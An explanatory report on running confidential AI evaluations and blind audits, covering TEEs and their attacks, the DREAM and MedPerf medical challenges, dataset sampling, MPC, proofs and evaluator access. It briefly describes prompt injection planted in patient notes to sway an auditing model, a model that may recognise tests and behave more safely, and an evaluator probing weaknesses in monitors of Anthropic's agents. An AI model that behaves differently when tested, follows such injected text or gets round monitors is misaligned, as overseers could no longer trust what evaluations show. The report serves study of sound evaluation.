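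The easiest improvement is for the evaluator to check the report with its own software, or pay a third party to do it, before releasing the key to the questions. ANSSI recommends separating the key service from the cloud company in this way, but warns that a failure of either one then stops the whole system. Independent verification moves the test from the first row to the second, but it doesn't help if the report is forged.

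Evaluators can make forgeries harder by accepting only particular processors. If they accept any genuine Intel processor, an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use that one key to make forgeries. Chuang and colleagues describe how some blockchain projects responded to TEE.fail by checking that a server was in a secure data centre, or by listing the individual processors they would trust. But if the listed processors are in the developer's own data centre, the list protects the evaluator only from outsiders, not from the developer.

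Neutral hosting would keep the developer from having physical access to the hardware. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a host that all parties trust to be impartial, with clear agreements on access, data and disputes. The developer may object, since its weights would leave its buildings and the host could use the same attacks to steal them. A neutral host could also be hard to find, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models as well as rent out servers.

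### Adding cryptography to the hardware

Google's 2026 system for adding up encrypted numbers from phones doesn't rely on a TEE alone, because Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding weaknesses in TEEs.

A server can add numbers it can't read, as in this simplified example. Three phones hold the values 1, 0 and 1. Each adds a secret random number, say 57, 23 and 88, and sends the result, so the server receives 58, 23 and 89. The server adds these up and keeps the last two digits, which gives 70. The secret numbers add up to 168, whose last two digits are 68. Subtracting 68 from 70 gives the correct total, 2, and the server never needs any single phone's secret number.

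In Google's system, small groups of phones share the information that unlocks the total. The result includes random noise. Each phone sends its data in a single message. Earlier versions required phones to stay online for several rounds. The TEE proves that the server is running the published software. Google is using the system to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work.

An evaluator could combine scores from several test sites this way, but could not hide the questions from the machine that answers them. The model needs to read each question, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that computing on encrypted data was not yet practical for AI models of this size. If the hardware fails, nothing else protects the questions.

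### Tests that can't be made secret again

The evaluator can limit the damage from a leak by using each test once. The developer first publishes a hash of its model, which commits the developer to that version. The evaluator then sends the questions to the TEE, collects the answers and treats the questions as public from then on. A later leak can't improve the score, unless the attacker also found a way to alter the test while it was running.

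This requires a new set of questions for every test, which is expensive if experts have to write them. It works well for arithmetic problems that a program can generate, but poorly for questions about biological weapons, which may be dangerous to publish at any time. A developer that has seen one set may also be able to guess what the next will look like.

After a security failure, a company can replace a broken processor, install new firmware and change its keys, but it can't make a developer forget a test or make a thief return every copy of a model's weights. The owner may not know about a leak. If an evaluator ran a secret test on an AMD server before the Mior fix, a valid attestation report doesn't prove that the questions stayed secret, because the operator could have forged the report.

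## Can an auditor judge a model on data the auditor never sees?

AVERI could read every answer in the Gemini trial because it supplied the prompts. An auditor who tests a medical model on a hospital's records may get back only a few totals and be unable to open a record to find out what went wrong. Researchers have run tests on hidden records since at least 2016, mostly without a TEE.

### A breast cancer test on hidden mammograms

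In the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, which ran from November 2016 to November 2017, teams competed to write software that could predict from a screening mammogram whether doctors would diagnose a woman with breast cancer within 12 months. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reports that the data comprised more than 1.2 million images from about 311,000 examinations. Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health provider, supplied the images for the competition, and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden supplied a second set to check the results. The teams could not download or view any of the images.

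Each team therefore packed its software in a container, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The organisers ran the containers behind a firewall on cloud computers donated by IBM and Amazon. Half of Kaiser's data was for training, so the programs could learn from images the teams never saw. The organisers used another fifth for leaderboard scores, at most nine per team, and the remaining 30% for the final ranking.

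The training runs also produced logs, which could have carried patient data out. *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* (Ellrott, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) describes how the organisers limited the size of the logs and checked them before returning them. It recommends debugging on simulated or public data instead. The challenge didn't use a TEE, and neither paper mentions random noise. The organisers could read both the images and the software, so everyone had to trust them.

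126 teams took part and 31 entered the final round. Only 1.1% of the women had cancer, so a program that always answered "no cancer" would have been right about 98.9% of them. The organisers therefore used the area under the curve (AUC) rather than accuracy. AUC is the probability that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with cancer than to one without, and guessing gives 0.5. Using only the latest images, the median team scored 0.611 and the best 0.855.

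The best program was much less accurate than a radiologist. When the organisers set it to catch the same share of cancers as Kaiser's radiologists (85.9%), it wrongly flagged 31.5% of the cases without cancer, compared with 9.5% for the radiologists. Combining the eight best teams' programs with the radiologists' decisions lowered the false-positive rate to 8%. The 20 best programs ranked in almost the same order on the Swedish data as on Kaiser's (a rank correlation of 0.98), so a quirk in one provider's records probably didn't decide the ranking.

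These results are convincing, but only the teams were prevented from seeing the data. The organisers could look at it if a score seemed odd. They could also correct a test set and rerun every program, which Ellrott and colleagues consider a major advantage of collecting software instead of predictions. An auditor who has only the scores would need the data holder's help to do either.

### Sending models to many hospitals

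In 2023, MLCommons launched MedPerf, its platform for testing medical models on hospitals' own records. In *MedPerf* (2021), Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues call this method federated evaluation. According to *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), a MedPerf benchmark is a set of containers that prepare the data, run reference models and compute the scores, and an administrator must approve it.

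In one challenge, MedPerf tested 41 models at 32 sites, according to Dana-Farber, a Boston cancer institute whose researchers helped develop the platform. The models outlined brain tumours on MRI scans. By August 2024, 51 institutions had joined a follow-up study, according to MLCommons.

Each hospital runs the containers on its own premises, so it could in principle copy the model. A version announced in August 2026 uses a TEE to prevent this. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that it runs in Google's Confidential Space, with Intel TDX and an H100 GPU, as in the Gemini test. Neither Google nor any participant is supposed to be able to view the patient data or the model's code during a test. The known attacks on TDX also apply here, though Google has less reason to cheat when others own the model and the records. In an earlier proof of concept,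 MLCommons put the dataset in a TEE with software that enforced the hospital's rules for using the data, and each side checked the other's attestation.

One model in the brain tumour work reached 95% accuracy at one hospital and 63% at another. This gap is a very good reason to test at more than one hospital, but the two numbers alone don't show its cause. Mitchell mentions differences in patients, scanning methods and equipment as general reasons a model might do worse elsewhere. He doesn't give the number of scans or define accuracy. For a program that outlines tumours, accuracy could mean how closely its outline matches a doctor's. If so, part of the gap might come from doctors at the second hospital drawing their outlines differently.

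### Audits of platform data

The Dailymotion pilot is a better example of a blind audit because the outside researchers never saw the records. It was part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of more than 120 governments, online companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand. The coalition ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn. The pilot didn't use a TEE, and Beers and Toner don't mention any noise in the results. It didn't need an extensive legal review because the researchers never received the data.

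In every such project Beers and Toner knew of, the company could refuse any question. They suggest that legislation could require companies to cooperate with important research, such as the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would make social media companies give researchers access to internal information if the National Science Foundation had vetted their projects.

TikTok has built an open-source system called ManaTEE that adds a TEE to this workflow. According to TikTok, researchers write their code using substitute data, and the code then runs on the real data inside a TEE, which attests to the program that produced the result. But TikTok still decides which data the program receives.

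This table compares the other arrangements:

| | Who could read the records | Who could read the model | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM challenge | The data holders and the organisers | Its developer and the organisers | No |
| MedPerf at the hospital | The hospital | Its developer and, in principle, the hospital | No |
| MedPerf in Confidential Space | The hospital | Its developer | Yes |
| Dailymotion pilot | Dailymotion | Dailymotion | No |

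None of the published accounts of these four mentions adding noise to the results. Omitting noise may be reasonable for a few scores on thousands of patients, but it would become risky if many developers could send models to the same records.

### What a score can't explain

Suppose a hospital tests a model on scans from 1,000 patients, half of whom have a certain disease, and tells the auditor that the model was right about 630 of them. The model may be bad at reading scans from this hospital's machines, but the hospital may also have stored the scans in a format that the software misread, or recorded some of the diagnoses wrongly. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness (the software that runs the test) rather than a lack of ability. An auditor who could read a few dozen of the 370 failures would probably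 find the cause quickly. The Cambridge team needed to see its model's answers to tell that about a tenth of them were in the wrong format.

Wrong labels distort a score in a predictable way if they are random. If 5% of the labels in a yes/no test are wrong, a model that is really right 90% of the time will score

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%

The second term covers cases where the model and the label are both wrong and so agree. A perfect model would score only 95%.

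Systematic errors are worse. If the labels come from doctors who tend to miss small tumours, a model scores better by missing those tumours than by finding them. The DREAM organisers avoided much of this problem by using biopsy results, but a woman whose tumour nobody found within a year still counted as healthy.

Surprising results are also harder to explain when teams can't see the data. Schaffter and colleagues expected the programs to improve when they could use earlier mammograms and clinical information, but the best AUC rose only from 0.855 to 0.858. They suggest that the teams may not have made full use of the extra data. A team that could have compared images of the same breast from two different years might have found out why the gain was so small. The hidden labels also did not show where the tumour was, and teams that had trained on outside images with marked tumours did significantly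 better.

An auditor who sees only scores can't detect false records either. A TEE can prove which program ran, and a hash can identify the file it read, but neither can show whether the patients in that file are real. How much this matters depends on the data holder's interests. Kaiser had little reason to favour one team's software over another's. Dailymotion, however, supplied the data that researchers used to judge Dailymotion itself, and could have left out some of the videos, though nothing suggests that it did. Beers and Toner write that future systems could include checks to stop a company from deleting its model's prediction logs.

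Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for deception, warns that a model may recognise a test and behave more safely than it would in use. A blind auditor would see only a better score. An auditor who could read the model's reasoning might notice references to being tested.

### Access and evidence

Some AI companies have promised to give outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful. Its distinction between access and evidence also applies to data the auditor never sees. Running a program on a million hidden records gives an auditor a lot of access, but the number it returns is evidence only if the auditor can connect it to a claim about the model.

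*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes three questions for connecting a test result to a claim: what exactly is the claim, what did the test measure, and do the two match? Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. Anyone can read the GPQA questions and dispute those claims. When the data is hidden, the auditor has to take the data holder's word for what the test measured.

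The DREAM challenge does well by this standard, because "predicts a cancer diagnosis within 12 months" is a precise claim and the test measured exactly that. Many claims about AI safety are vaguer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She also writes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report. If she is right, a blind audit suits this risk poorly, because researchers are still working out what to measure and need to look at the raw material.

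More detailed reports would help. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site by members of an international network of official evaluators, recommends sharing enough information for others to understand and trust the results. This conflicts with privacy when the data is hidden. Breaking down the 370 failures by age, scanner and diagnosis would help the auditor a lot, but it would also produce many small groups, which a data holder would normally suppress.

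### Checking a random sample

Rajore and colleagues propose that an auditor check a hidden dataset by reading a small part of it. The auditor picks 100 items at random, asks the data holder for them, and approves the dataset only if every one is sound. If a share p of the items is sound, the chance that all 100 pass is roughly p^100. For p = 0.95, this is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

So a dataset in which fewer than 95% of the items are sound has less than a 0.6% chance of passing. The size of the dataset hardly matters, though the chance is slightly lower for a small one. The probability that an approved dataset is bad is a different figure, because it also depends on how common bad datasets are.

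A data holder could cheat by waiting for the auditor's choice and then correcting only those 100 items. To prevent this, the data holder first publishes a commitment to each item, which Rajore and colleagues compare to a locked box. The commitment hides the item, and nobody can change the item once the commitment is made. One way to make a commitment is to hash the item together with a long random number, which stops outsiders from guessing the item and checking the guess.

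1. The data holder sends the auditor one commitment for every item.
2. The auditor picks 100 of them at random.
3. The data holder reveals those items and their random numbers.
4. The auditor confirms that they match the commitments, then judges whether each item is sound.

The data holder could still show the auditor a good dataset and run the test on a bad one, so the developer and the auditor need the same commitments. At the start of the test, the TEE receives the full dataset and its random numbers, and it can be programmed to run only if they match the commitments. Without a TEE, the data holder would have to provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the data matches the commitments without revealing the data.

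The rule works well for detecting a very bad dataset, but it is too strict for ordinary ones:

| Share of items that are sound | Chance that all 100 pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A dataset with 2% bad items may be usable, yet the auditor would reject it 87% of the time. Estimating the share of bad items would usually be better. If the auditor finds three bad items among the 100, the true share is probably between about 0.6% and 8.5%. The auditor can then decide whether that much error could account for the differences between models.

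Sampling also works poorly when the important cases are rare. The final part of the DREAM data covered 25,657 women, of whom 283 had cancer. A random sample of 100 women would include about one of them on average, and about a third of the time it would include none. The auditor could instead sample 100 women from the cancer group, but that would reveal the records of more than a third of the group and wouldn't uncover cancers that the hospital had missed. If 50 women in the healthy group actually had cancer, a random sample of 100 records from that group would have only an 18% chance of including at least one of them.

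The method also assumes that the auditor can judge each item separately. If a hospital leaves out its most difficult patients, every remaining record is sound, so any sample will pass. A genuine-looking record also doesn't prove that the patient exists. To check, the auditor would have to compare the sampled records with something the data holder can't easily change, such as a laboratory's own copy of the biopsy results. Rajore and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques may fail to identify problems with a benchmark.

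Finally, the auditor reads the 100 items. This is acceptable for a secret test, because its owner can retire those questions and write new ones, but a hospital can't replace patient records once an auditor has read them. If ten auditors each draw a fresh sample, up to 1,000 people lose some of their privacy.

### Automatic checks and reference models

Rajore and colleagues' other proposal reveals no items. The auditor writes its checks as a program, which runs in the TEE and returns only the results, or even a single pass or fail. The program can examine every record, not just 100. It can count duplicates, missing labels and diagnoses dated before the patient's birth. It can also check the dataset as a whole, such as whether it contains enough patients over 70, which judging records one at a time would miss.

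The program will find only the problems its author thought of. An auditor who has never seen the records may not know that one hospital writes "0" for a negative result and another writes it for a missing one. MedPerf reduces such differences with a data preparation program for each benchmark. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* says this only partly solves the problem, because MedPerf lacks a complete system for translating each hospital's formats and meanings into common ones.

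MedPerf's reference models could help an auditor tell whether a low score comes from the model or the hidden data. The auditor can run a well-studied model, whose usual performance it knows, on the same records. If a new model scores 95% at one hospital and 63% at another, and the reference model also drops by about 30 points, the second hospital's data is probably unusual or faulty. If the reference model does equally well at both, the problem is more likely to be in the new model. The comparison is only a clue, because both models might have learned from the same kind of scanner, but it takes little effort and reveals only one more score for each hospital.

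An auditor can also bring a few cases with known answers, to check that the test software reads the images and records the answers correctly. Similarly, the *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge*, a 2023 competition to rate the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays, let participants first try out their containers on 12 practice cases. If the model fails on cases that it passed in the auditor's office, the test software is probably broken. But this check doesn't test the quality of the hospital's records.

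### Letting a cleared person read the records

A more direct solution is to let someone read the records on the auditor's behalf. The data holder would approve this person, who would work inside its secure environment and report only findings that both sides had agreed on, such as the number of wrong labels. This resembles OpenSAFELY's output checking, except that the reader would see the records. The reader should not work for the data holder, because an employee might have reasons to overlook its mistakes.

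In the earlier example, the model was marked wrong on 370 of the 1,000 patients. The reader could examine a random 50 of these failures. If 15 had wrong labels, about 30% of all the failures, or 111 patients, would really be correct answers, and the model's score would rise from 63% to 74%. With a sample of 50, the 30% could be off by about 13 percentage points either way. The reader should also check some of the 630 successes. If 5% of those had wrong labels, about 32 successes would be failures, and the corrected score would fall from 74% to 71%.

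None of the automatic checks could have provided this correction, and the auditor needs to receive only a few numbers. But a person has now read private records, and everyone else has to trust that person's judgement. Two readers who work separately and report how often they disagree would make the findings more reliable.

AI companies are starting to give outsiders similar access, but to company secrets instead of patients' records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier in its development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. Apollo has been moving towards the role of embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument is sound,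 because an auditor can't learn from a model's score whether the company responds to its own warnings.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

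### Letting a language model read the records

A language model running in a TEE could do some of the reading instead and report only agreed findings, much like the trusted go-between that Shumailov and colleagues proposed. An open-source prototype from 2026 works this way with an open-weight model. The two sides first sign a plan that lists the data each will supply, the exact prompts and code, and the outputs that may leave the TEE. The TEE then runs only that plan.

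For the hospital, the plan might be for the language model to compare each recorded diagnosis with the doctor's notes and return the number of mismatches. Unlike a fixed program, the model could process notes written in many different styles. It could also read all 1,000 records, while a person might read only 100.

Its mistakes would matter most when real problems are rare. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, and that the language model catches 90% of wrong labels but also flags 5% of correct ones. It will flag

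0.90 × 20 + 0.05 × 980 = 67 records

Only 18 of the 67 flagged records have wrong labels. An auditor who relied on the count alone would conclude that 6.7% of the labels were wrong, when the true figure is 2%. A cleared person could read the flagged records and remove the false alarms. This would take far less time than reading everything and would expose 67 patients' records instead of 1,000, but two wrong labels would still go unnoticed.

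A dishonest data holder could also manipulate the language model by adding a sentence to a patient's notes that instructs the model to report the label as correct, an attack known as prompt injection. Because both sides need to be able to examine the model before they trust it, the data holder can download the same model, try thousands of sentences in private and submit only the one that works. The auditor could have a second program search the records for suspicious instructions, but the data holder could test sentences against that program too if it knew how the program worked.

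Keeping the model secret from the data holder would make such practice much harder, but a secret model could encode private data in its answers, for example by falsely reporting an error whenever a certain patient is in the data. Limiting the output to one yes or no caps the leak at one bit per run. The two sides could also use several models from different makers and release only the majority answer, so that a single rigged model couldn't control the result.

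The data holder also needs a way to challenge a false accusation. It could submit further evidence, such as a second laboratory report, for the model to evaluate inside the TEE. But a dishonest data holder could then try one excuse after another until the model accepted one. A permanent public log of rejected appeals would make this visible, though somebody would still have to judge whether a long list of appeals came from a dishonest data holder or an honest one with a problem such as a faulty hospital scanner.

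A language model can judge only the records it receives, even if it makes no mistakes. If a company is supposed to submit all its logs but withholds the embarrassing ones, the model will correctly find no problems in the rest. The auditor would have to inspect the company's systems to confirm that the TEE receives the complete logs, and return periodically to check that nobody has changed the connection.

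## What does it cost, and when do contracts, on-site testing or cryptography serve better?

A TEE isn't the only way to run a confidential test. If the two sides can agree on somebody to trust, they may not need one. TRUCE, the Microsoft system for secret tests, supports five arrangements, which Rajore and colleagues describe in terms of who trusts whom:

- Trust the developer. The evaluator sends the questions through the developer's API and relies on the developer not to train on them.
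- Trust the test's owner. The owner runs the model on its own computers. This suits open-weight models.
- Trust a third party, which receives both the model and the test and can read both.
- Use a TEE in place of the third party.
- Use secure multi-party computation (MPC), a cryptographic method in which the two sides' computers work out the answers together without either seeing the other's data.

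In 2024, Rajore and colleagues timed the last three on H100 GPUs:

| Model and number of test items | Third party, per item | TEE, per item | MPC, per item | Data moved by MPC in the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (language), 5,153 | 0.053 s | 0.054 s | 12.3 s | 199,000 GB |
| BERT-Base (language), 1,821 | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.3 s | 1,440 GB |
| VGG16 (images), 10,000 | 0.00055 s | 0.00058 s | 0.33 s | 3,170 GB |

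At these speeds, a TEE adds about three seconds to a four-and-a-half-minute Llama test. With MPC, the same test takes almost 18 hours and moves about 39 gigabytes per item. The two computers were connected at 24 gigabits per second, and moving the data over a one-gigabit line could take 18 days.

The timings come from only ten samples per model, and the models are old. But Asad and Grunseid's tests on newer GPUs also showed little slowdown in a TEE. MPC is still far slower than a TEE.

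### Computing on numbers that neither side can read

Suppose a test question contains the number x = 6, the model contains the weight y = 7, and the two sides want the product. The evaluator splits 6 into two random-looking shares, such as 106 and −100, keeps one and sends the other to the developer. The developer splits 7 in the same way. Each computer can add shares without any help, but to multiply, the two need three random numbers a, b and c, where c = a × b. They hold these as shares too, so neither knows them. They then reveal x − a and y − b, which look random, and use the identity

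xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

If a = 4, b = 2 and c = 8, this gives 8 + 4 + 20 + 10 = 42. Each computer works out only its share of the 42, and uses that share in the next step. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed size, so that a single share reveals nothing.)

A language model performs billions of multiplications. It also has steps, such as checking whether a number is positive, that each take many more messages between the computers than a multiplication does.

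Unlike a TEE, MPC doesn't require anyone to trust a chip. If a dishonest developer tapped the memory of its own server, it would find only random-looking shares of the questions. But Rajore and colleagues explain that both sides have to know the model's architecture, which a TEE can hide, and that the most efficient systems assume both sides follow the procedure. MPC also doesn't show which model the developer used, unless the developer has committed to one in advance and the computation checks the commitment.

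*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use MPC, homomorphic encryption (which computes directly on encrypted data), or both. The largest model run this way grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024, and has not grown since. These figures exclude a 70-billion-parameter system that encrypts only part of the computation and a 16-billion-parameter one that uses only a fraction of its weights for each token.

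They also projected the time and data needed to run a 70-billion-parameter model. The fastest method would take about two minutes per token, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection, and would move 58 gigabytes of data per token. It would also need about 1.4 terabytes of secret keys, which would take 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. Other methods would take from 8 minutes to several hours per token. A test of 1,000 questions with 100-token answers would take 133 days by the fastest method, not counting the keys. These figures are extrapolated from much smaller models, but the method would be impractical even if the projected times were ten times too high.

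Faster systems keep appearing, but the gains are modest. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) report speeds 1.24 to 1.5 times those of Sigma, the software behind TRUCE's MPC timings. Even a 1.5-fold speedup would only cut the time for a Llama item from 12.3 seconds to about 8. Claims of bigger improvements are hard to judge, because Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 pairs of systems had directly comparable published results.

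MPC is much more practical for small models. The VGG16 test in the table, with 10,000 images, would take less than an hour, so a hospital could plausibly test an image classifier this way. Designing a model for MPC helps a lot. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a small model that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein. With the drug, the protein and the weights all secret, each server sends 481 megabytes per prediction using a standard method and 41.5 megabytes using a better one. Keeping only the drug secret reduces this to half a megabyte. In a confidential test the weights are secret too, so the evaluator should expect something closer to 41.5 megabytes.

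### Proving which model answered

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer publishes a commitment to its weights, runs the model on its own computers, and returns each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights. Unlike an attestation report, the proof doesn't depend on a key inside a chip, so an attacker can't forge a proof by extracting such a key.

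However, this method doesn't hide the test from the developer, whose computer has to read a question to answer it. A proof can hide the question from people who check the answer later. Proofs are therefore more useful for showing a regulator or customer which model gave an answer, as the signed receipts in the Cambridge prototype do.

| | Hides the questions from the developer | Hides the model from the evaluator | Shows which model answered | Relies on |
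|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its hash | The chipmaker, and nobody tampering with the machine |
| MPC | Yes | The weights only | Only with an added commitment | Usually, both sides following the procedure |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes, at least the weights | Yes | Cryptography |

A cryptographic proof takes much longer to make than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an existing system, took 388 seconds to make a proof for Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check it. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), zkLLM can make a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 2,048-token text in under 15 minutes, while another system takes 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B. *zkComposer* (2026), from AMD, shows that running more than 16 parallel threads doesn't make one proof system any faster, because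 the threads are waiting for data from memory.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of tools for governing AI models in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined sells such proofs. It rates the technique "Requires R&D".

An evaluator could save time by asking for only a few proofs. The developer would first commit to all 1,000 answers, and the evaluator would then pick 20 at random. At 388 seconds each, the proofs would take just over two hours instead of four and a half days. If the developer had used a different model for 10% of the answers, the chance of catching it would be

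1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A developer that replaced only a handful of answers would probably escape.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster check. The developer commits to every number the model computed, then reveals the numbers on one path through the network and the weights that connect them. The commitment takes 6 milliseconds and the check takes 12. But the evaluator sees some of the model's weights, and the check covers only part of the calculation.

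### Testing a model's internals

An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding a dangerous skill may want to study its activations, but developers are reluctant to allow this because enough activations would reveal the model's weights.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, proposes a solution in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The model would run in a TEE, and the evaluator's code would reach it only through a standard interface that provides signals for analysis but not the weights. A separate component would control everything that leaves the TEE. Developers could choose between three set-ups that divide trust differently.

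In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) say the evaluator could use the interface to record activations, or to change them and see how the model's behaviour changes. The evaluator could also trace which of the model's specialised parts handle a token, and measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input.

The protection depends heavily on the egress limit, which caps how much data the evaluator can take out. A table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights takes up about 34 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so with a 1-megabyte limit the evaluator can get at most about 3% of that one table, whatever its code does. One megabyte is still plenty for a useful result, but small secrets such as the architecture would also fit, so someone has to check the results for them.

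Pour Demain considers the TEE hardware ready for use but says the interface still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a more general gap between the secure audit systems that are possible and those in use.

Pour Demain has measured the speed of a simpler version with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The results come from McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work at Tinfoil, the company whose TEE service it used. In ordinary use, the TEE slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7%. With a tool that copies out activations, it slowed the model by 33.4%. (They give a range of 33–38% for GLM-5.1, but their table suggests that the higher figure belongs to another model.)

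Most of the extra delay comes from the processor having to send the GPU hundreds of separate instructions for each token. Normally, the software records the sequence of operations for a token, and the GPU replays it on a single instruction. The tool can't copy anything during a replay, so the operations have to be sent separately. The TEE slows down communication between the processor and the GPU but hardly affects the GPU's own calculations.

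These percentages understate the total slowdown, because they compare protected and unprotected runs in the same slow mode. In the detailed timings, apparently for the other model, a task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with the tool but no TEE, and 2.168 seconds with both. The protected test took almost five times as long as ordinary use, mostly because of the tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that using the slow mode only for the layers under study would regain some speed.

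### What the rules ask for

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adds that the evaluators should get "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to internal parts of the model and to versions without safeguards.

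The code doesn't define "appropriate" in practice, except that it may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels to match these terms:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Term in the code | Suitable for |
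|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as token probabilities | Substantial | State of the art | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full, including activations and further training | Comprehensive | More innovative | A decision on release that depends on the result |

The match with the code is their interpretation, and regulators may see it differently. On this scale, AVERI had roughly AL1 access in the Gemini trial. Pour Demain's interface could give an evaluator much deeper access to a model, but the developer would still have to supply information such as its training methods and internal test results.

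Time is another problem. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with so little time can't spend it negotiating a TEE test and reviewing code, so they and the developer would have to agree on the set-up before the model is ready.

Some laws require audits of the company as well as the model. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules, including the duty to publish a safety framework. An auditor can't establish compliance from test scores, even if a TEE protects them.

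Hurel and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied the security risks of giving outsiders access to AI models. Google funded the work, which drew on 39 experts and three workshops in late 2025. They identified seven risks: model theft, reconstruction of a model's abilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the test ends.

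A TEE that shuts down after each test helps with several of these, particularly theft and lingering access. It doesn't stop an evaluator from learning how to bypass the safeguards, because the evaluator can learn that from the answers. RUSI therefore combines technical measures with procedures and contracts, and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. This is sensible, but it mainly addresses what the developer could lose. None of the seven categories specifically covers a developer learning the evaluator's secret questions.

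### Contracts and staff time

The simplest way to protect an evaluator's questions is a contract in which the developer promises not to record them. Trask and colleagues, who propose TEEs for this purpose, acknowledge that such contracts and zero-logging systems have long kept outside evaluators' test prompts confidential. Both work with any model and don't slow it down.

A zero-logging contract is also far better than ordinary terms of service. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey of research papers which found that 42% may have exposed test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under terms that let OpenAI use it to improve its models. The exposed data totaled 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. The survey doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but a zero-logging contract would have forbidden it.

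The evaluator can't easily tell, though, whether the developer has kept its promise. It can check this by holding back half the test. Suppose the evaluator sends 500 questions to this year's model and keeps 500 similar ones secret. Next year, it sends both halves to the developer's new model. If the model scores about 70%, chance alone will rarely produce a gap of more than 6 points between the two halves, so a score of 78% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones would suggest a leak. This check exposes the second half too, and would miss a small leak.

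Two sides using a TEE still need a contract that settles who gets the results and who is liable if something goes wrong. They must also review each other's code. Preparation and review took most of the 2024 pilot. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that a developer may have few people who know how to set up the safeguards, and that these people may have no time. They also note that a TEE test still requires everyone to be online at once.

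Much of this work is necessary only once if the code and the agreement stay the same. A TEE is therefore more worthwhile for an evaluator that runs the same program on many models than for one that rewrites its test each time. Standard agreements would help, as would a single contact person at the developer. Companies in other industries already provide such a contact for auditors.

### Working at the developer's offices

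In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, became the first to assess a leading AI developer's internal systems with an embedded evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how the evaluator, a METR employee, spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

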